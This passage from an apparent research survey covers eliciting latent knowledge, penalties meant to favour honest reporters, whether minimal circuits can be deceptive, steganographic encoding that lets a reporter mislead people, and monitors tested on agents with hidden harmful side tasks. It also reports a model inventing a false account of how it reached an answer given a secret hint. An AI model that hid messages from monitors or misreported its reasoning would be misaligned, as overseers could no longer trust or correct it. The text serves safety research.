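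In these cases the camera shows a safe diamond about half the time. When it does, the simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations, tampering and a safe diamond. Over many cases, it reports tampering 25% of the time, a safe diamond 25% of the time, and both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator's corresponding figures are 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which are consistent with independence. So people could penalise the suspicious pattern in the simulator's answers without knowing what happened in any single case.

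A simulator could fake the right correlations, but it would first have to discover where people's expectations are wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues worry that a model only twice the size of the human model might expose the same errors, using negligible compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. They say their general argument that a reporter could cheat such checks with little compute is far from conclusive, so this objection is much weaker than the counterexample to the complexity penalty.

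### Penalising late information

The last of the three penalties depends on when the predictor computes things. It produces the video last, and a reporter that needs the finished video is probably simulating a viewer. So training could penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads, as well as for its own computation.

Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed the rip, because the rip determines what a viewer will believe.

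In the counterexample, the thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this rule ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter then fails in exactly the case people care about. The Alignment Research Center found that schemes in which the reporter chooses a small set of activations to read, a limit covered in the next section, fail for nearly the same reason.

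Christiano and colleagues are still particularly optimistic about combining this penalty and the one on computation time with checks across many cases. They think improved versions could plausibly force even a dishonest reporter to use honest translation somewhere in its calculation, though they put the chance below 50%.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A related dispute is about systems that mislead people on purpose. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could ever be a "daemon", a program that has its own goals and predicts well only because doing so serves them. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, so its size measures how much computation it does.

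Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a daemon, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict. This resembles the hope that a small monitor lacks the capacity to plot, although his question was about the smallest circuit for a task, not any particular small model. He also explained why this would be difficult to prove. The obvious method is to remove the scheming from a daemon, but someone could scramble the circuit so well that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

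A commenter on Christiano's post argued that a small circuit could generalise badly without any plotting. Suppose its task is to do as well as humans at leaving descendants. It would pursue useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food, rather than work out from first principles how each action affects reproduction, and it would keep pursuing them where they no longer help. Selecting for less computation might therefore exclude schemers but still favour shortcuts like this. Christiano accepted the point and limited his conjecture to programs that perform well as a means to some other end.

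Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the limited conjecture probably fails. The argument has three steps:

1. For some tasks, the smallest circuit trains a model and then runs it. "Classify this image according to this training data" might be such a task.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the training inside the circuit produces a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into a single varied task. The smallest circuit for it has to contain the same training procedure, so on some inputs it will run the deceptive model.

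The size penalty applies to the circuit that does the searching, and a fast search does not necessarily find a fast model. If the inner search selects for short programs, for example, any protection from the outer penalty is lost. The circuit could store a table of answers instead of searching, but Hubinger replies that such a table grows with every problem added to the task, while a learning procedure does not.

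Critics in the comments objected to the first step. They argued that people use machine learning because they can't write a good program directly, but if the smallest circuit is available by assumption, it could already contain the good programs. Hubinger replied that for a broad enough task, such as finding the lowest point of any convex function, it is hard to see what would work better than a search. Another commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on any property of deception. It shows that if a smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then a smallest circuit for some single task also misbehaves. This leaves open whether the misbehaviour ever occurs.

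Hubinger concludes that a time penalty can't be the entire solution but could be one part of it. The argument applies to some overseers more than others. A linear probe does no learning while it runs, so it has no inner search for the argument to apply to. A language model used as a monitor can learn from examples in its prompt, and a penalty on the monitor would not automatically apply to whatever it learns there.

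### Perfect labels and imperfect ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which facts influence which others, what a system can see when it makes a decision, and what determines its training score. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine. Nobody can check an answer about sunshine directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training score.

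They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, given what it has observed, and a truthful answer as one that is correct. A system can be honest and mistaken, so training on correct answers rewards truthfulness directly and honesty only indirectly. They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, in suitable environments.

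Their two main theorems concern a system that is "robustly capable", meaning that it gets the best possible score under any change to its environment. In the first theorem, the evaluators make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, and every robustly capable system reproduces the evaluators' judgements instead of answering honestly. In the second, the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any robustly capable system over another, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluators.

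A penalty on complexity or computation breaks that condition, because it creates a preference between systems that score equally well. The second theorem therefore doesn't count against capacity limits. If anything, it supports them, because it implies that perfect labels are not enough without such a preference.

The first theorem is harder to get around. When copying the labellers' mistakes improves the score, a reporter with limited capacity can stay honest only by scoring worse than it could. For example, a limit below 600 bits excluded the model of the labellers but left some training errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing the incentive to copy mistakes by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better. They also estimate that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 labelled cases, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000,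 since even a single systematic error could favour the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. The Game of Life example depends on them using different variables, so the theorems don't establish which of the two reporters is easier to learn.

### From the worst case to ordinary ones

Christiano and colleagues found their counterexamples through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" wins by describing one possible world, however unlikely, where it fails. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. A win for the breaker shows that a penalty doesn't always select the translator, but it doesn't estimate how often the penalty would fail on the predictors people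 actually build.

So if they had a powerful AI system and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different combinations of these penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. They expect a reporter that fails on new cases to fail mostly by repeating what a person would have said, so a warning that no person would have given is worth taking seriously even if it comes from only one reporter. The scheme would stop working if the training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

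Penalising complexity may also work less well in ordinary cases than in the thought experiment. The argument for it depends on the simulator needing its own model of people. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and probably already has such a model, which a reporter attached to it could read. Christiano and colleagues recognise this possibility but set it aside, because a solution would also have to work when the reporter builds its own model of people.

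Limiting the size of a probe trained on a language model may not favour honest reporting. If the model's activations represent both "the diamond is gone" and "a viewer would think the diamond is safe", a probe may need only a single set of weights to read either, so the limit gives no reason to expect the honest one. The limit would help a great deal if a small probe could read the truth but only a larger one could read the viewer's belief. Experiments can test which is the case for a given model by training probes on examples where the truth and the viewer's belief agree, then checking them on examples where they differ.

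## Limiting what an overseer is allowed to read

Penalties on complexity or computation restrict how an overseer works out its answer, but developers can also restrict what it reads. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes an extreme version for a human overseer, as part of a training scheme called iterated amplification. In this scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the pieces to copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then learns to produce the team's answer by itself, and the process repeats with the improved assistant.

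Christiano worries that some messages, which he calls attacks, would stop a reader from cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade a person to sabotage their team. Ten copies of that person would be no safer, because the same argument would persuade all ten.

His solution is to keep every piece too simple to contain an attack. To measure simplicity, he imagines picking questions at random, using a mixture of the ordinary ways in which a person might think of one. If μ(Q) is the chance of picking question Q, its complexity is

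k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. The scheme works only if the team can split every question above some low level of complexity into simpler ones, and if the simplest attack is more complex than that level. The team could then process a long and dangerous message without any member reading a dangerous part of it.

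Splitting a question produces simpler sub-questions only if each one leaves out some information about the original. "When did this happen?" could be part of many larger questions, so it is more likely to come up than any one of them. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 sub-questions, each sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from.

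### An overseer that fits in a table

Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He would feel unsafe with 10^30, and he doesn't know where between the two attacks would start to appear. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words already allow 10^8 combinations, and eight words allow more than 10^30.

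If an overseer accepts only 10^8 different inputs, developers could replace it with a table listing the answer to each one and check the table, which nobody could do for 10^30 inputs. Christiano estimates that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million a year. He thinks that deliberately searching for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible.

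Limiting what an overseer can read has a different aim from limiting how much it can memorise. A lookup table consists entirely of memorised cases and can hold any set of answers, so its capacity is as large as its number of inputs allows. An overseer of this kind would be safe because people had checked the entries. It wouldn't need to learn a general rule, because it would never receive an unfamiliar input.

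Limiting what an overseer can read loses knowledge that people can use but can't explain. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without knowing how they do it, but only if they see the whole sentence. If each member of the team sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepts this, and expects that after enough rounds the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary.

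Dai's objection also applies to being helpful. To help someone, an overseer has to notice when a request is ambiguous and guess what the person would object to, and people do much of this by intuition. An overseer that sees only fragments will probably take them too literally. Christiano suggests that the system could learn missing skills from outside sources, including human experts. But an exchange long enough to convey a skill might also be long enough to corrupt the expert.

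Christiano's reply uses image classification, another skill that seems to require seeing everything at once. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a simpler claim about two lines meeting at an angle, and so on. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge looks at it. After three rounds of this game, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

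In 2018, OpenAI tested a simpler game in which a judge had to identify an image from a few pixels chosen by two debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a more careful version, which divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. On handwritten digits, a judge trained on random cells was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a network that saw the whole image. But when the judge saw the four cells that made it most confident in that network's answer, it was also right 99.2% of the time.

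Other ways of choosing the cells were less helpful. A single adviser named an answer and then revealed the four cells that best supported it. The harder the adviser searched for persuasive cells, the less often its answer was correct, and accuracy fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six sets of images. Adding an opponent who also chose cells prevented this decline, but accuracy never rose more than 2.9% above what the adviser achieved without searching. Training the judge on cells that players had chosen helped much more. On digits, the judge then reached 95.8% accuracy with a single adviser and up to 92.3% with a debate. An overseer that sees only part of the input therefore depends heavily on whoever selects that part, and it needs training on the kinds of selections they make.

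### Making a predictor depend on honest answers

Some researchers have proposed using a narrow channel to get honest answers from the reporter in the vault example. The reporter sees the start of the video and answers questions in plain language. A second model then has to predict the rest of the video from those answers alone. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its language ordinary.

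Suppose the thief's fake screen rips long after the theft. A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the second model has no reason to predict the rip, and training penalises the bad prediction. An honest reporter mentions the screen, which gives the second model a reason to predict the rip. Honest answers should therefore lead to better predictions, as long as predicting some of the training videos requires more understanding than a human viewer has.

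The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can hide information in its wording. If each of ten sentences has eight equally natural phrasings, the choices can carry 30 bits. When people have no idea of the answer to a yes-or-no question, the reporter could also give either answer, and 40 such answers carry up to 40 more bits. It could then report to people that the diamond is safe while passing information about the screen to the second model. The second model might even query the reporter for the original video piece by piece and ignore everything else.

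Developers could allow only short answers from a fixed list and require them to be consistent with each other. This makes hiding information harder, but the reporter can still choose among several consistent sets of answers. When tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts uncertain, including whether tampering took place, so the reporter could use even its answer to that question as part of a code. The Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this, and it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only because of this objection. The proposal is also more plausible when the second model has little computing power, because decoding a hidden message takes computation.

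Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues warn in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that language models are beginning to show an ability to hide messages in text. Older detection methods require a reference for what innocent text would look like, and developers often don't have one.

Another proposal restricts the reporter's input to a few of the predictor's activations. If the reporter chooses which ones to read, it can stop once it can predict what people will believe. Developers could instead fix the activations for each question in advance, but the predictor might store information as a list of statements in no predictable order, so no fixed place would contain the answer. They could also hide activations from the reporter at random, hoping that it can then only translate honestly. That fails if simulating a person needs far fewer activations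 than translating does.

Developers might also compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the reporter needs to answer a particular list of questions. The Center points out that the most compact summary could come from simulating a person. Such a summary would record what a person would believe and discard everything that means nothing to people, including facts an honest reporter would need. The Center is unsure whether anyone could compute this summary, and expects a practical compressor to partly translate the predictor's state and partly imitate people.

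### Sixteen concepts at a time

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, by reading the model's activations. The system has two parts connected by a narrow channel.

The encoder takes 4,096 activations at each token, which is a word or part of a word. It scores them against 32,768 learned patterns, called concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a few extra trainable weights, uses these 16 concepts to answer a question, without access to the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that would be useful for many questions.

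This channel is still much wider than the one Christiano had in mind. Picking 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits per token, even without recording how strong each concept is.

Huang and colleagues trained the system in two steps:

1. They cut web text into groups of three consecutive 16-token pieces. Llama read the first two, the encoder read Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. This trained both parts without any labels.
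2. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. They used 78 attributes for training and kept gender and age for testing.

LatentQA, the comparison system, has the same kind of decoder but gives it all the activations. On gender and age, the system with the bottleneck did worse than LatentQA after a little training on web text, and about as well from 36 million tokens onwards. The bottleneck caused no lasting loss of performance here, but it brought no clear gain either.

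The results were more mixed on tasks further from the training data. In one test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to name the harmful action from Llama's activations on the prompt. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time with 16 concepts, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Allowing 32 concepts instead of 16 improved results, but allowing 64 sometimes made them worse, probably because the decoder had trained only with 16.

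In another test, Llama received a secret hint containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked directly whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, and it did best with no bottleneck. In a third test, the researchers added a concept to Llama's activations and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. With enough training, the decoder did as well reading 16 concepts as reading the full activations.

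These comparisons changed the channel's width only after training, so they are weak evidence about what a decoder would learn from a wider channel. Huang and colleagues did train with more concepts, and found no significant improvement.

Comparing the decoder without its bottleneck to LatentQA is a more direct test of whether limits help an overseer generalise. The two have the same structure and input and were trained on the same data. They differ only in that the decoder was trained with a bottleneck. The decoder was substantially better at recognising the jailbreaks, which suggests that the limit improved what it learned and that the benefit remained after the limit was removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck made the decoder attend to finer details. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model.

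They also hoped that people could check the decoder's answers by looking at the concepts behind them. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder named legal liability as the reason about half the time, and a concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also includes full stops, so it might be active on many harmless prompts too. In another example, the descriptions of the concepts that helped the decoder identify a user as male referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so a concept can evidently carry information that its description leaves out.

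### What else gets through

The same problem affects concept bottleneck models, which must base their decisions on concepts that people have named. A bird classifier of this kind first scores each feature, such as red wings or a curved beak, and then predicts the species from the scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. Scores of 3.1 and 3.2 might both mean "red wings", while the difference between them gives the classifier information about the background.

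To test this, they left some features off the list of concepts and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the concepts explained. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, the reduction was 18.1% for the colours of the floor and walls, and 20.6% for the orientation of the scene, which was irrelevant to the task.

Their repair adds an information bottleneck to each score. It penalises

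I(Z; X | C),

the information that the score Z carries about the image X beyond the concept C. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to setting a target of 3 for yes and −3 for no, adding noise to the score, and penalising its squared distance from the target. Small differences between two "yes" scores then become both costly and unreliable.

The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained under a strong penalty. Leakage is the average reduction in uncertainty about omitted features that are relevant to the task.

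| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

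In the first two rows, the named concepts reveal little about the right answer, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from information it wasn't supposed to use. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy isn't a bad thing, because the models still predict the concepts about equally well. For an overseer, that depends on whether the named criteria are all that should count. If they are, the repair shows that the overseer was ignoring them, but if the list is incomplete, the repair makes the overseer worse at its job.

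Leakage can also be hard to measure. On the coloured shapes, a weak penalty reduced the measured leakage to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%. A medium penalty reduced it to 0.2%, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. The measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls, so information about the shape itself must still have been leaking under the weak penalty. On everyday photographs, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage.

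*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary text as the channel. One model describes a single set of activations, and another has to reconstruct the activations from the description. This is similar to the proposal for a second model that depends on a reporter's answers. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and the descriptions helped AI agents find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

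But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. They keep it readable by first training the writer on summaries of text by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and by penalising it for drifting. The descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, the description for a text about a royal dynasty might include a false claim that the text mentions a particular king.

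*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. The researchers trained one writer in the usual way and started another on deliberately false descriptions. After training, the reconstructions captured 70% of the variation with the usual writer and 68% with the one started on false descriptions. But a judge model found 7.6% of the usual writer's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other writer's. Training had also made the usual writer less truthful, lowering the share of its claims judged plausible from 21% to 7.6%.

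This does not prove that the false descriptions contained a hidden code. They nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a writer trained only on the paragraph about that last word achieved 67%. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the second model could learn. In either case, good reconstruction was not evidence that a description was true.

The length limit did remove one kind of unwanted content. The researchers trained a writer to end every description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Descriptions could be at most 150 tokens long, and the demand used up tokens without helping the reconstruction. It disappeared within 100 rounds of training. So a length limit can remove statements that carry no information about the input, but a false statement that helps the second model can survive.

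A narrow input can also cause an honest reader to miss information. The writer normally receives activations from one layer of the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes test models that each had a secret word. For six of them, the writer revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once was better at picking up this early information.

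### Monitors that saw less

Restricting what a monitor reads can help even when nobody trains it. Researchers asked language models to review records of AI agents at work as personal assistants, programmers and machine-learning engineers. Each agent had a main task, and in some runs it also had a harmful side task. The monitors gave each record a suspicion score, and the researchers checked how well the scores separated harmful runs from innocent ones. They compared monitors that saw:

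- only the agent's actions;
- only its written reasoning;
- both in full;
- a description of the main task and short excerpts, which a first model had picked out after reading everything.

The researchers tested eight combinations of monitor and setting. In seven, monitors did better with the excerpts than with the full record or the actions alone. The actions alone were never the best option and were the worst in five, so the reasoning was useful.

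On the programming tasks, monitoring with excerpts caught 16.8 percentage points more of the harmful runs than the next-best method, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor and a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent runs. The gain rose to 31.5 points when the larger GPT-4.1 scored the excerpts. Longer reasoning also seemed to make monitoring harder. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught 61.7% of the subtler side tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without its extended reasoning mode, but 20.0% with that mode on, when the records were about ten times longer.

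These results show that a monitor can do worse with a longer record. They can't show that less information leads an overseer to learn the intended rule, because these monitors learned no rule from labelled cases. Filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models date from 2025, so newer monitors may gain less from it. Excerpts had the advantage in every case except Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the personal-assistant tasks, where the full record worked best. The model choosing the excerpts often left out the most suspicious passages there.

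## Experiments on classifiers: memorised exceptions, shortcuts and copied errors

Most controlled tests of whether limiting a model's capacity changes the rule it learns have used classifiers, which sort images or sentences into categories. In 2020, some experiments found that small networks avoided a shortcut that large networks used, while others found that small networks were especially prone to shortcuts. Much of the difference between these results comes from how heavily training weighted the examples where the shortcut fails.

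### Rare groups in photographs

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds had water behind them. A network could therefore use gender or background as a shortcut. Each dataset divides into four groups, such as blond men, and the researchers recorded each network's error rate on the group it did worst on.

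With ordinary training, that error rate was high whatever the size of the network. They then reweighted the data so that all four groups counted equally. For example, a case from a group that makes up 1% of the data gets a weight of 100, and one from a group that makes up 50% gets a weight of 2.

With reweighting, small networks did better on the worst group than large ones. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The wide networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, the researchers varied the number of features available to a linear classifier. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and every classifier that fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew, so selecting a model by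 average accuracy alone would have led to a large one.

The large networks seem to have memorised the few blond men in the training data without learning anything that applied to other blond men. A simulation shows how a preference for memorising fewer cases can lead to this. The shortcut fails on 300 of its 3,000 training cases. The intended features are noisy, so even the best rule based on them gets about 480 cases (16%) wrong. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore has fewer exceptions to memorise. When the researchers removed the shortcut, or made it fail as often as it worked, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

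Reweighting doesn't help a model that is large enough to fit every case. A linear classifier trained for long enough settles on the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training cases, and counting a case 100 times doesn't move that boundary. A small model has to make some errors, and reweighting makes errors on blond men add more to its training loss.

Removing data worked better. The researchers discarded cases from the larger groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. The shortcut then failed on half of the remaining cases, so a network that relied on it would have had far more to memorise. A large network trained on this subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had an average error of 11.3% and a worst-group error of 25.6%.

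So limiting model size helped, but balancing the data helped more. Both methods depended on someone knowing the shortcut, because the researchers needed to know which group each training case belonged to.

### Small models as shortcut detectors

Researchers often don't know the shortcut in advance. Two teams tried to find it with a small model, on the theory that a model with little capacity mostly learns shallow patterns.

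Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a version of the language model BERT with 4.4 million parameters on MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then examined 1,000 training cases that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had answered "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a word like "not". In another 43%, it had answered "follows" and the two sentences shared at least five words. Other researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

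A test set called HANS includes sentence pairs on which the second shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The small model got 0.4% of such pairs right.

Sanh and colleagues used these mistakes to train a standard BERT with 110 million parameters. They froze the small model and, for each possible answer, added the two models' scores:

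combined score = small model's score + BERT's score.

Training adjusts only BERT, to make the combined score favour the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and BERT scores them equally. If the small model scores the right answer 4 points higher, the combined probability of that answer is 98%, and the example barely changes BERT. If the small model scores the wrong answer 4 points higher, the probability of the right answer is 2%, and the correction to BERT is about 55 times as large. BERT therefore learns mostly from cases the small model gets wrong. After training, BERT is used alone.

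| Model | MNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, second sentence doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, combined scores | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, both kinds of training | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The combined scores doubled BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but lowered its MNLI score by about 3 points. The gains were smaller on a question-answering test with distracting sentences added to the passages, where BERT's score rose from 54.0 to at most 56.8.

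The method fails if the small partner model is too capable. Sanh and colleagues tried partners of up to 41.4 million parameters. When trained with the largest, BERT correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but only 3% of those in which it does. Its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The larger partner had learned much of the real task, so its mistakes no longer isolated the shortcut.

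Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a small model and a large one together. They rewarded the small model for being accurate by itself, which encouraged it to learn the simple patterns. They also pushed the two models to use different information, so that the large one would learn other patterns. The small models had at most half as many parameters as the large ones.

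This improved accuracy on every test set designed to make a shortcut fail. The biggest gain on real data was on questions about pictures, where a model can often guess from the question alone, for instance by answering "2" to any question that starts with "How many". Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4% on a test set with different common answers. It rose only from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, and from 78.4% to 80.0% on photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds. Replacing the small model with one designed to capture the known background shortcut raised accuracy on the animal photographs to 87.7%, so the small model had captured only part of that shortcut. When Clark and colleagues gave both models the same capacity, the result was often worse than ordinary training.

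In both projects, the large model generalised better, and the small one was useful because it generalised badly. This is compatible with the CelebA results, where Sagawa and colleagues' small networks also did badly on rare groups without reweighting. The sentence pairs were not reweighted, so a small model lost little by ignoring the rare exceptions. The real task may also have been too hard for a model with 4.4 million parameters. In that case, the capacity limit excluded the intended rule and left the shortcut, as the tightest limit did in the 1,000-case example.

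A developer could still use a small model to help train a large overseer, by looking for patterns in the small model's confident mistakes. But this depends on accurate labels. If the small model confidently disagrees with a wrong label, adding the two models' scores together pushes the large model to learn the labeller's mistake.

### Copying a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how a model learns from labels that contain a less capable model's mistakes. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new cases, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. The researchers worked at OpenAI and used models up to GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

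They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copies its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

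When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Students trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10%. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. This is evidence against the idea that a smaller overseer will be less likely to reproduce its labellers' mistakes.

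Burns and colleagues suspected that the student did well because a small model's errors are hard for a different model to reproduce. They tested this with linear probes on a set of science questions. The supervisor and student probes read the activations of the same language model, but the supervisor could use only the first k, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations a weight of zero.

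The supervisor trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 cases for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned the supervisor's errors. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's error rate. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

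In a more extreme test, they gave each question an extra sentence that revealed the supervisor's answer. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

A linear probe can recover much more when the features it reads differ from those its supervisor uses. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs for probes on larger vision models that had learned without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A probe trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same kind of probe trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so AlexNet's labels were enough to recover about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the correctly trained probe. The probes on science questions were also linear but still copied errors, so a small trained part was not enough to prevent copying. Copying also depended on whether the supervisor's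 errors were easy to reproduce from the frozen model's activations.

This is a problem for overseers that learn from people, because large language models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic.

### When to stop training

Stopping training early is one way to keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment increased the recovered share of the gap by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels. A developer without them could stop when the student agreed best with the supervisor's labels, but this gave only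 about a third of the gain.

Burns and colleagues also tried limiting the student in other ways, including stronger weight decay and low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how training can change each layer. In preliminary tests, neither improved results noticeably. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor, worked much better. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

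If a supervisor can provide unlimited labels, a student flexible enough to fit them all will eventually copy the supervisor exactly, so it has to stop training early to do better. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study simple networks under this assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. They prove that a student in this setting can beat its supervisor purely because it is larger, but only if it stops early.

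With a limited number of labels, the answer depends on how many there are. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a supervisor that can recognise only easy features and a student that can also recognise hard ones. When cases contain both kinds of feature, the supervisor labels them correctly using the easy one, and the student can learn the hard one from them. On cases with only hard features, the supervisor guesses, so half of those labels are wrong.

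In their simulation, the supervisor was right 85.1% of the time. The outcome depended on the number of labels it gave the student:

- With 75 labels, the student memorised them and did about as well as the supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, the student fit all of them, including the wrong ones, and still beat the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it learned the wrong labels.

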